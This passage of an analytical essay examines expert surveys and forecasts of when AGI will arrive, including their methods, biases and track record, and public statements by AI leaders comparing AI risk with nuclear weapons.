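The group then used several methods to estimate when the automated researcher would arrive. One projects the improvement in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing which experiments to run, and gives July or September 2027. Another extends the trend in how much faster Anthropic's employees say AI makes them, and gives mid-2028. The group's full model gives February 2027 when limited to runs that match the 1.7 figure.

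These results agree fairly well, but they are less independent than they look because several of them depend on data about a single company. The low end of METR's range puts Anthropic's rate of progress at 1.3 times the historical rate. If that were the true rate, AI would account for a speed-up of only about 1.2 times. The group assumes that same level for May 2026 in one of its calculations, so most of the sudden acceleration behind the new forecast would disappear.

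Other forecasters moved in the same direction but not always as far. Croxton reported that Sentinel, a forecasting group, brought its date for superhuman AI forward from 2031 to about 2028. Earlier in the year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, as he writes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). A major reason for the change was AI's rapid progress in mathematics. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers an automated researcher in 2027 somewhat less likely than not and worries that some people are overreacting. But Mowshowitz would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, provided nobody slows development.

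Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, is among the best-known critics of short timelines. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a debate Patel published in late November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would produce systems better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median for full automation was 2040, which is early by the standards of the spring surveys. It is more than 15 years before the date LEAP's experts implied for AGI, even though full automation sounds like the harder test.

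The November forecasts are good evidence that some careful people found the new data persuasive, but they do not show how far AI researchers in general have changed their views. These individuals are not a representative sample. Someone who has just moved a forecast by several years has a reason to publish, and a journalist has a reason to report it, while people whose views stayed the same usually attract less notice.

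### Why the dates are decades apart

New evidence explains part of the difference between LEAP and the November forecasts. While the survey was open, the length of the longest software tasks that a model could complete 80% of the time rose from 1.5 hours to just over 3 hours. The experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours. LEAP's panel might well give earlier dates today, especially since most groups had underestimated recent progress (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

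IST's median respondent was 90% confident of AGI by 2040, while interpolating LEAP's figures gives a chance of about 22% by the same year. The two surveys overlapped in time, so news cannot explain this gap. Some of it may arise because IST did not define AGI.

The way each survey summarized its answers adds to the apparent difference. A "best guess" can mean the most likely year. If someone thinks AGI could come soon but might also take very long, the most likely year falls before the median, as it did for *AI 2027*. IST's 2032 may therefore not be comparable with LEAP's 2050. This does not explain the 90% figure, however, because that figure is a probability.

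Definitions explain even less of the gap between the AI safety leaders and LEAP. Automating more than 90% of all jobs would require machines that can do a great deal of physical work, which LEAP's test leaves out, so the safety leaders should have given the later date if the two groups thought alike. They gave 2033, against an implied 2057 or 2058 for LEAP, so the difference must come mainly from who answered. A commenter on the safety survey noted that people in such a group are selected for being very worried about AI, and probably also for expecting AGI soon. Someone who expects AGI in 2080 has less reason to make AI safety a career today. Sarma and colleagues raise a similar concern about AI researchers in general, who may have entered the field because they were optimistic about it.

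Large differences can appear even without this kind of selection. In the 2016 AI Impacts survey, respondents from Asia put the 50% date for HLMI 30 years away, while those from North America put it 74 years away. They had all published at the same two conferences and answered the same question. Respondents from Asia also gave earlier dates in 2022 and 2023. Researchers who read the same papers are unlikely to have had such different information about the technology, so much of the gap probably comes from their general expectations about how technology develops.

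The forecasters who follow AI most closely also disagree about what will happen after AI begins to automate AI research. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey in which people who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted 2025 test results about as well as people who expected it later. The two groups had very different expectations for the next decade, even though they expected similar things from the next year's models.

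An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose two forecasters agree that AI will take over AI research in 2028, and that AGI would then take another 20 years at the old rate of progress. One thinks automation will make progress ten times as fast, and so forecasts AGI in 2030. The other thinks progress will be only one and a half times as fast, because experiments will still need chips, electricity and time to run, and so forecasts AGI in 2041. Their forecasts differ by 11 years even if they agree about every AI system that exists today.

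In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median respondent thought there was about an even chance that the argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own development, was broadly correct. Yet the median estimate of the chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions was 10% within two years of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 60% within 30 years. Lifland and colleagues, by contrast, think AI could go from automating its own research to beating top experts at virtually everything within about a year. METR's estimate changed their views so much because it bears directly on the size of the speed-up, which ordinary test scores do not measure.

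## How good survey forecasts are as evidence

When forecasts of the same event are decades apart, most of them must be badly wrong. Critics also object to who answers the surveys, what those people can know, and how researchers word the questions and combine the replies. The people who run the surveys have answered most of these objections. Some of the forecasts can now be checked against what happened, though the record is small.

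### Who answers

The 15% response rate in AI Impacts' 2023 survey is not unusual. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26% and suggests a rate of about 10% for a mailing as large as theirs. A low response rate biases the results only if the people who reply think differently from those who don't.

There is some evidence against the concern that people who expect AGI soon are more willing to answer questions about it. Of those who started the 2023 survey, 95% finished it, so few people left after seeing what it was about. Only 7.6% had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI might arrive. For the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 406 people who had replied and 399 who had not, and found only small differences in citations, seniority, gender and country of origin.

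Such checks cannot show whether people who responded differ in opinion from people with similar careers who did not. In the 2024 round, Grace invited those who declined the survey to give their reasons. Only 12 out of tens of thousands did, which is too few to measure anything. Two of the 12 mentioned wanting to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as support for slowing AI down.

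An invented example shows how much self-selection could shift the forecast. Suppose half of those who reply give high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) an 80% chance by 2047 and the other half give it 20%, for an average of 50%. If researchers in the first group are twice as likely to reply as the others, they make up only a third of the field, and the field's true average is 40%. The 2023 forecast rises by about two percentage points a year before 2047, so the corrected 50% date would be roughly five years later, or somewhat more if the curve flattens. Even this strong bias would move the date less than the wording of the question, which moved it by 17 years.

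### Whether building AI helps anyone predict it

Grace and colleagues describe their respondents as experts in AI research rather than in forecasting. In their paper on the 2016 survey, they mention a long study by Philip Tetlock in which political experts predicted events less well than crude statistical extrapolation did. They reply that technology may be easier to predict than politics. Individual breakthroughs are surprising, but long-run progress in computer hardware, genomics and solar energy has been remarkably regular, and AI researchers could use similar trends in their own field. This is a good argument for forecasting by extending trends, but an outsider with the same data could do that too.

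If inside knowledge helped much, people with more of it should give different answers. In 2016, neither seniority nor citations predicted when a respondent expected HLMI. *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's launch post for its panel, compares computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of these groups, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, while chance alone would produce about 20. The groups may agree because they all know the important facts, or because none of them has much relevant evidence.

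Sarma and colleagues, in their review for RAND, write that even coworkers who have similar training and see the same evidence often disagree widely about AGI. Averaging many poor forecasts can still produce a good estimate, because errors in opposite directions cancel. But averaging doesn't remove errors that all the forecasters share, and the 2,778 researchers probably share quite a few because they follow the same conferences.

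Grace's more practical reply is that governments cannot avoid guessing. A government that speeds up or restricts a technology is already acting on some guess about the future, and the stated guesses of many informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge. That seems to be a good reason to ask researchers, but it doesn't justify trusting the year they give. A survey is much better evidence of what researchers believe than of what will happen, and Grace calls the forecasts rough estimates.

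### How wording and arithmetic shape the date

In all three rounds of the AI Impacts surveys, the fixed-year question, which asks for probabilities, led to later forecasts than the fixed-probability question, which asks for years. The two questions should produce the same curve, because someone who names 2040 as the year when the chance reaches 50% should answer 50% when asked about 2040.

One plausible explanation is that each wording hints at an answer. Respondents asked how likely the event is within 10, 20 and 50 years can give a low probability for all three without feeling unreasonable. Respondents asked to name the year by which it has a 90% chance of happening are nudged toward accepting that it almost certainly will, and only have to decide when.

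Nobody knows which wording gives better forecasts. Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance in earlier research, so they averaged the forecasts from the two wordings, and later rounds of the survey used the same method. The average falls between two answers, one of which may be much better than the other.

Changes in forecasts over time are better evidence than the forecasts themselves, because they can be measured using the same question wording. If the wording biases answers by the same amount each time, the change between surveys is still accurate. Among people asked the fixed-probability question, forecast HLMI dates moved earlier between 2022 and 2023 by far more than chance would explain.

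The published date also depends on how the answers are combined. AI Impacts fits a curve from the gamma family to each respondent's three points. These curves start at zero today and climb toward 100%. AI Impacts then averages everyone's probabilities for each year, and the published date is the year in which the average reaches 50%.

In symbols, if F₁(t), F₂(t) and so on are the n respondents' probabilities that the event happens within t years, the published date is the t for which

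(F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n = 1/2

This need not be the date that the median respondent would give. Take three invented respondents, A, B and C, who put an even chance of AGI 10, 20 and 100 years away. To keep the arithmetic easy, give each of them the simplest curve in the gamma family,

F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/m)

where m is the number of years until that person's even chance.

| Years from now | A (m = 10) | B (m = 20) | C (m = 100) | Average |
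|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 29% | 7% | 29% |
| 20 | 75% | 50% | 13% | 46% |
| 23 | 80% | 55% | 15% | 50% |

The median respondent is B, whose date is 20 years away, but the average curve takes 23 years to reach 50%. If C decides that AGI will never happen, the median is still 20 years, but the average curve takes 29. The average curve can also reach 50% before the median date. If the even-chance dates are 10, 80 and 100 years away, the median is 80 years, but the average curve reaches 50% in about 42 years, because by then the respondent with the 10-year date is almost certain that AGI will have arrived.

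Both summaries are legitimate. The average curve reflects how confident each person is, and the median date shows what someone in the middle of the field thinks. The choice made little difference to the HLMI forecast in the 2016 survey. The average curve gave 2061, while the median that Grace and colleagues used to compare their results with another survey was 2057.

Distant dates depend more on the fitted curve. People who received the fixed-year question in 2023 usually gave no probability for anything beyond 50 years, or about 2073. If someone thought full automation of labor was still less than 50% likely by then, the date when their forecast reached 50% came from the curve's assumed shape. The published date of 2116 therefore depends partly on a conventional choice of curve.

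### A vote share reported as a probability

The Forecasting Research Institute published LEAP's first results in November 2025. Panelists had read three descriptions of the world at the end of 2030, with slow, moderate or rapid AI progress. In the rapid version, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops cures for cancer. The experts' average answer for this scenario was 23%, which both the report and the launch post presented as the chance of rapid progress.

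But the 23% was a forecast of how panelists would vote in 2030, not a probability. Yarrow Bouchard, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the problem and tried several times to explain it. Bouchard then passed the argument to the pseudonymous blogger titotal, who raised it with the institute and later wrote *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

A version of titotal's arithmetic shows why the difference matters. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 23% chance. The forecaster expects 90% of the panel to vote "rapid" if it happens and 20% to do so even if it doesn't. The expected share of the vote is then

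0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 ≈ 0.36

LEAP scores these answers by squared error, which rewards giving the expected share, so this forecaster should answer 36%. Under the same assumptions about how the panel votes, a forecaster who answers 23% gives rapid progress only about a 4% chance. The real panelists may have had quite different assumptions, and the survey did not ask what they were.

The institute corrected the report and the launch post, which now give 23% as the share of panelists expected to choose the rapid scenario. It defended the question on the grounds that a forecast of "rapid progress" can't be scored unless someone judges the outcome, which the panel does by voting. Ezra Karger of the institute added that asking about other people's votes helps separate a stubborn forecaster's own opinion from the view of the group. He also said that the error had no large effect on the report's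 five main findings. titotal agreed that the rest of the report could stand, but pointed out that only a handful of its 18 questions were about AI progress in general, so readers were especially likely to quote this one.

The new wording describes the question correctly, but it doesn't correct the answers of anyone who misread the question. The question was three and a half pages long, and at least one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading it. If many others did too, the 23% figure mixes probabilities with vote shares. Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario included household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher, so anyone who expected less progress had no scenario to choose.

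titotal suggested asking for the probability directly and adding a separate question about the vote that the institute could score. That would have cost panelists little time. Meanwhile the old reading survives: an automatically generated summary beneath the corrected *Introducing LEAP* still gives experts' chance of very rapid progress as 23%.

### Old answers with a new date

Readers can also misunderstand when a forecast was made. The two-year delay before a journal published AI Impacts' 2023 survey has already caused this confusion. Sarma and colleagues, writing in early 2026, call it the most recent large expert survey, cite it as a 2025 paper and mention a 13-year shift from a survey "conducted just one year earlier". Someone who read only their summary would think researchers had changed their minds in 2024 or 2025, but the shift took place between 2022 and 2023.

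The same summary wrongly says that full automation of labor requires economic deployment, although the survey told respondents to ignore adoption. Language models drafted most of the RAND review, and its human authors directed, checked and revised the text. Whether a model or a person made the mistake, it shows how easily a summary can misstate a survey's definitions.

Grace points out that the 2023 results were public more than a year before the journal published them, so people who followed the field could see them while they were still current. The delay misleads only readers who assume the opinions date from publication, but that is an easy mistake. It matters because forecasts shifted so much in little more than a year that the same people might give a very different date three years later.

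### The record so far

Older surveys do have one advantage, which is that some of their predictions can be checked. In 2016, researchers gave these dates for an even chance that AI would outperform humans:

| Activity | Date given in 2016 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 2024 | Roughly on time for widely used languages |
| Writing high-school essays | 2026 | About three years early |
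| Driving a truck | 2027 | Not yet due; driverless trucks have run on some highway routes |
| Writing a bestselling book | 2049 | Not yet due |

By 2024 the best language models translated common languages at least as well as most fluent amateurs, but were weaker in languages with little written text. Chatbots were writing good school essays by 2023. Driving a truck on a chosen highway in Texas is much easier than doing the whole job on any road and in any weather, so the 2027 date may well prove too early.

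A 50% date is the year by which a group thinks a milestone has an even chance of having happened, not a prediction that it will happen in that year. If the group's probabilities are accurate, about half of its milestones should arrive before their 50% dates. Of the two milestones that can be scored here, one came early and the other about on time, which is compatible with both good forecasts and fairly poor ones.

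In 2023, respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel by roughly the mid-2030s, well over a decade sooner than respondents had expected in 2016. But for 15 of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues could compare with 2016, the expected date had moved later. This was partly unavoidable, because the surveys kept including tasks that AI might already have mastered, and respondents in 2023 could not give a date before 2023. If respondents in 2016 had expected AI to master a task by 2021, for example, the expected date could only move later.

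#### Coding and mathematics

More recent forecasts of AI's performance in coding and mathematics have mostly been too low. In late 2025, LEAP asked how well the best AI model would do on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%, the median forecast for the end of 2030, soon after the survey closed.

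This miss is a little less dramatic than it sounds. A reader of the post pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Before that, the four best models had solved one each, and three different problems between them. Five out of 15 is compatible with a true success rate between about 12% and 62%. The question also asked for the highest score by any model, and with many models and few problems, one can easily score well by luck, though forecasters should have allowed for that. The error also fits a pattern, since the Forecasting Research Institute had found earlier that domain experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other tests, of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

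The Millennium Prize Problems are a better test, because nobody disputes that they are hard. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven famous unsolved problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for solving each. In 2025 the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help solve one by 2040.

The forecast event happened within about a year, and has since happened again. In September 2026, a group of about 10,000 AI agents at OpenAI resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. The agents found a proof in 88 hours, and another model took 17 more hours to write it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The agents relied heavily on a strategy developed by two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, but the proof still meets the forecast's condition,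 which required only substantial assistance from AI.

On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof consisted of about 17 million lines of code, with no paper to explain it. The next day the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, which maintain Lean and its main library of mathematics, endorsed it. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) reported that the Lean community had announced its "full confidence" that the proof is correct.

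Taken alone, the 60% forecast was correctly above 50%, and it was also higher than history suggested. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* counts Navier–Stokes as only the second of the seven problems to be solved. One solution in the first 25 years implies about a 45% chance of another within 15 years, with or without AI, so the experts did expect AI to speed up progress.

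Their timing was much further off. The median expert gave a 60% chance of a solution within 15 years, which is about 6% a year if the yearly chance is constant. That makes the odds against a solution in the first year roughly 16 to 1, or longer if the expert expected the chance to grow as AI improved. AI Impacts' respondents were even further off, since their 2023 answers put AI solving a long-standing mathematical problem around the middle of the century.

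#### Forecasts for 2025

Forecasters did better over a single year. Early in 2025 the website AI Digest collected predictions from 421 people, and Epoch AI later compared the median answers with the results.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
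| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The first two forecasts were almost exact, and the third was somewhat too high. Forecasters had some help because OpenAI's o3 model had already raised the FrontierMath score to 24% and the SWE-bench score to about 72%. Anyone who had followed the news already knew about much of the year's apparent gain. The median forecast for Cybench was 20 points too low. Some respondents had expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that suggested an ability to carry out cyberattacks.

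Forecasters were less accurate about AI's effects outside the laboratory, and their errors went in both directions. Revenue was almost twice the forecast. An outdated starting figure explains some of this gap, but even tripling the correct figure of about $6.4 billion would have given only $19 billion. Public concern rose much less than they expected. These errors matter more than the test scores for the comparison with nuclear weapons, because that comparison is about effects on the world.

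The 421 forecasters were also an unusual group. Most came through AI Digest's newsletter and social media, and half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. Their success shows that people who follow AI closely can predict test scores a year ahead. LEAP's panel, which was more varied and forecast further ahead, did worse on coding and mathematics.

### From narrow milestones to AGI

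AGI as the surveys define it requires many abilities, and it arrives only when the last of them does. Forecasters have underestimated AI on several tests of reasoning, but that alone is not a reason to move their AGI dates forward by the same amount. Suppose AGI needs advanced mathematics, which forecasters expect in 2040, and reliable vision, which they expect in 2050. If the mathematics arrives in 2026, the AGI date is still 2050, unless AI that is good at mathematics also speeds up work on vision.

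The misses are also correlated. Coding, mathematics and cybersecurity have all benefited from the same advance, training models to reason at length on problems with checkable answers. Someone who failed to foresee it would have been wrong about all three. It is safer to count these results as one large surprise than as several independent pieces of evidence that experts are always too cautious.

One large surprise is still some evidence, and LEAP's figures suggest how much. A quarter of the experts gave at least an 81% chance that AI would help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, while another quarter gave 30% or less. With a constant yearly chance, 81% means about 10% in the first year, and 30% means about 2%. A solution in the first year was therefore more than four times as likely on the optimists' view as on the pessimists'. By Bayes' rule, a reader who had trusted both groups equally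 should now favor the optimists by more than four to one, at least about mathematics. This makes early AGI dates more credible to the extent that the same people expect both early AGI and fast progress in mathematics, and for the same reasons.

The 2025 forecasts are much less useful for judging who is right about the next decade, because people who expect AGI early and people who expect it late predicted the test results about equally well.

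On balance, the record is a reason to widen the range of plausible AGI dates and give the early end more weight than the 2023 survey did, but it doesn't show how much to adjust 2047 or 2050. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, because there are too few to show whether events that forecasters call 30% likely happen about 30% of the time. They take some confidence from surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power all moving toward earlier dates. This agreement is weaker support than it would be if the methods were independent, because the people behind them see the same new AI models and read each other's work.

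They advise using forecasts the way defense planners use scenarios. Planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, because it is plausible and the consequences would be severe. They can also decide in advance which events would make them reconsider. The RAND review suggests one such trigger, AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, which would be a reason to re-examine the assumptions behind long timelines. When the review appeared in early 2026, that was still some way off. By November, leading models could complete projects of about one week, and at the current rate of doubling they will reach several weeks in the first half of 2027.

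## Public statements and whether they speak for the field

Most people who know that experts compare AI with nuclear weapons probably learned it from a signed statement or a famous person's remark, since few people outside the field read the surveys. Signed statements leave out much of what a survey records. Signers are self-selected and can only accept or reject a fixed text, and nobody counts the people who read it and declined.

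If everyone who signed a statement meant it, the share of the group that agrees is somewhere between the share that signed and 100%, because people who didn't sign may have disagreed, been busy or never seen the text. Usually nobody knows how many people could have signed, so the share that signed is uncertain too. A list of 1,171 signatures is 29% of a group of 4,000 but 3% of a group of 40,000.

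A survey also counts the people who say no. If a share r of those invited reply, and a share p of the replies are "yes", then the share of the whole group that would say yes lies between

rp and rp + (1 − r)

If 15% of the experts surveyed respond and they split evenly on a question, the share of everyone surveyed who holds either view could be anywhere from 7.5% to 92.5%. Because this range is so wide, researchers also need to check who replied, which is at least possible with a survey.

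Some researchers also decline to take part in surveys. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of the roughly 20,000 people AI Impacts invited to its 2023 survey. He read the questions and declined because he thought their framing promoted the idea that AI threatens human existence, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. His refusal lowered the survey's published response rate, whereas a refusal to sign a public statement for the same reason would not have been recorded.

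### The 2023 sentence

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside" other dangers to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent researchers in the field, and the heads of three leading laboratories: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Executives from Microsoft and Google also signed, but "notably not Meta", according to the launch post, *Statement on AI Extinction*.

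The sentence ranks priorities, and the priority a danger deserves depends on its size, its likelihood, how much extra effort would help, and how many people are already working on it. Someone could think nuclear war is ten times as likely as extinction from AI and still sign, reasoning that governments have spent decades on nuclear arms control and have barely started on AI.

"Alongside" also can't mean that the dangers are equally large, because pandemics and nuclear war are not equally large themselves. The sentence lists extinction, the worst possible result of AI, next to nuclear war in general, which most models suggest would leave survivors. Read as a claim about size, it would make the AI danger larger than the nuclear one. The sentence contains no probability, date or policy, and doesn't specify what kind of AI could cause extinction.

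Many readers took the statement to make a stronger claim than it did, and the organizers helped to spread that reading. In the headline of its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the Center for AI Safety described the risk as "on Scale with Nuclear War". The news site Engadget titled its article *AI presents 'risk of extinction' on par with nuclear war*. The statement that the signatories signed contained neither phrase.

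The statement was vague on purpose. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organizers wanted to "open up discussion" and explained in a preamble that people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks. A short text with no numbers is easy to sign, and each added detail would have lost some signatories.

### Pacing the Frontier

Three years later, employees of the companies that build the most advanced models published a more specific statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The number of signatures depends on the date. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* gives 1,134 when the statement was released on July 28. The statement's own page soon showed 1,171, and Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) gave a figure above 1,200 the day after the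 release. This time the signatories included Meta employees, among them its chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also signed.

The signatories write that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". They see a real risk that AI will then improve faster than people can understand or control it. Because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, the signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

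The signatories are asking for the ability to slow AI development, not necessarily for a slowdown now. A person who thinks AI should advance at full speed for another five years could sign, and so could a person who wants a halt tomorrow. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed to help establish "common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". In September, Amodei (2026) took a much stronger position in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for companies to start slowing the growth of AI's capabilities.

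The statement does not mention nuclear weapons, but two signatories made nuclear comparisons in comments they added in a personal capacity. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared an intelligence explosion to "a runaway nuclear chain reaction". Will Yager of Anthropic wrote that AI, "like splitting the atom", could bring immense benefit and immense risk. Gao was describing a process that feeds itself and Yager a technology with good and bad uses, so neither was estimating how many people AI might kill.

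Because it is restricted to company employees, the list is more informative than some longer ones. In October 2025, more than 100,000 people signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until certain conditions are met. Hinton and Bengio signed, but anyone could, so the total is almost no evidence of what AI researchers think.

### What prominent individuals have said

Some well-known people have estimated the probability of an AI catastrophe, often called "p(doom)". *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Axios, September 2026) lists several estimates. Hinton's is 10% to 20%, Elon Musk's is around 20%, and Amodei's is a 10% to 25% chance of a catastrophic outcome. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has said 99.99%. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high" in *AI researchers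 warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* (The Jerusalem Post).

These numbers are hard to compare because some people mean extinction by "doom", while others include the collapse of civilization or a permanent loss of human control. Most of the quoted figures also have no time frame. Hinton himself told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability "is really just making a wild guess".

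In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on what developers and governments do. On that view, his own estimate of 10% to 25% makes sense only together with an assumption about how carefully people will build AI.

Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs and the best-known skeptic among the field's senior figures, is the only person on Axios' list who directly compares likelihoods. He agrees that any estimate is a wild guess, but says that doom from AI is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Without a figure for nuclear holocaust, this gives only an upper limit on his estimate for AI. If he put the chance of nuclear holocaust at 1%, for example, his chance of doom from AI would be well below 1%.

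Other leaders have mentioned nuclear weapons in order to make quite different points:

- In August 2014 Musk wrote on Twitter that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes".
- In May 2023 Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI wrote that superintelligence would probably need "something like an IAEA", referring to the agency that inspects nuclear facilities.
- The same month, Hinton told *The New York Times* that AI differs from nuclear weapons in that nobody can know whether a company or country is working on it in secret.
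- In January 2026 Amodei said that selling advanced AI chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea".

Only Musk's remark is about how dangerous AI is overall, and "potentially" leaves the likelihood open. Altman was arguing for inspections and Amodei for export controls, while Hinton was pointing out a difference between AI and nuclear weapons. The four remarks do not all make the same claim, even though a journalist could put them under the headline "AI leaders compare AI to nuclear weapons".

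#### Predictions with dates

Company leaders have also predicted when AI will surpass people. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, published in late 2025, collects several of these predictions, including some with deadlines close enough to check.

| Person | Made in | Prediction | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | Late 2024 | AI more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025 | Missed |
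| Amodei | January 2025 | AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027 | Open until the end of 2027 |
| Altman | 2025 | AGI will "probably get developed" before President Trump's term ends in January 2029 | Open |
| Musk | Late 2024 | AI more intelligent than all humans combined by 2030, with "100%" certainty | Open |

Musk's first prediction was wrong on any ordinary reading, since at the end of 2025 the best models still could not do many jobs that a competent person could. He gave his second a probability of 100%, so if it is wrong, it will get the worst possible score under the usual scoring rules.

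With less than four weeks of 2026 left, no public model comes close to meeting Amodei's prediction of AI that is better than humans at almost all things, judging by Epoch AI's trials on its own staff's work. If "almost all things" includes physical work such as cooking and plumbing, meeting it by the end of 2027 would also require extraordinary progress in robotics. For desk work, the prediction looks much less far-fetched than it did in early 2025, when the forecast from the latest large survey of AI researchers was 2047. The AI Futures Project now gives roughly even odds to something stronger by the end of 2027.

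One correct prediction would be little evidence of Amodei's skill as a forecaster. He said "we will have" such systems without giving a probability, so nobody can tell whether he was nearly certain or thought it slightly more likely than not.

Gizmodo contrasts these predictions with LEAP's 23% figure for rapid progress, which it reports as a probability rather than a vote share. The surveys' median dates are stronger evidence for the same contrast, because they show that most researchers who answered expected AI to surpass people later than these executives did.

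### Whether the warnings serve those who give them

People who run AI companies can profit from saying that AI will be enormously powerful, even when they say it as a warning. The claim advertises their product to investors and can justify rules that hold back competitors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes this case against Amodei. When Amodei called for a slowdown, his company was leading the race and preparing to go public, with talk of a $30 trillion market for its products. Altman and Musk both responded favorably. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern may be genuine, and objects mainly to letting the industry regulate itself. China was also suspicious, calling the proposals a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

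Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's work on AI risk and regulation has drawn accusations of hype and regulatory capture, which means bending rules to suit the companies they are meant to restrain. He was working on AI risk in 2016, well before Anthropic existed, so he probably did not adopt the concern to sell its products. But he could be sincere and still exaggerate the risk or prefer solutions that suit his company.

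Executives at companies that sell AI don't all say the same thing about it. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, has called the pursuit of superintelligence "absurd", and Marc Benioff of Salesforce has described the excitement about AGI as "hypnosis". A financial stake is a reason to give a statement less weight as evidence, whichever view it supports, and to look for people who have no stake or who spoke against their own interest.

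Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned as a researcher at Anthropic in September 2026 and said that "neither company is acting responsibly", Common Dreams reported. Coxon accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing toward AI that improves itself. Several prominent researchers backed the warning. One of them, Paul Christiano, known for his work on making AI systems do what people intend, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

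People often treat a costly act as stronger evidence than a signature. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal for a pledge that would take effect only if enough researchers joined, relies on this idea: a willingness to act at personal cost is a stronger statement than a declared belief. A resignation is indeed good evidence that the person is sincere, but it's much weaker evidence that the danger is real. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the danger is small and each of 3,000 researchers has a one-in-a-thousand chance of resigning over it in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is

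1 − 0.999^3000 ≈ 95%

Journalists would report that resignation and ignore the 2,990 or more people who stayed. The number of people who resign and their stated reasons would be more informative than the fact that someone resigned.

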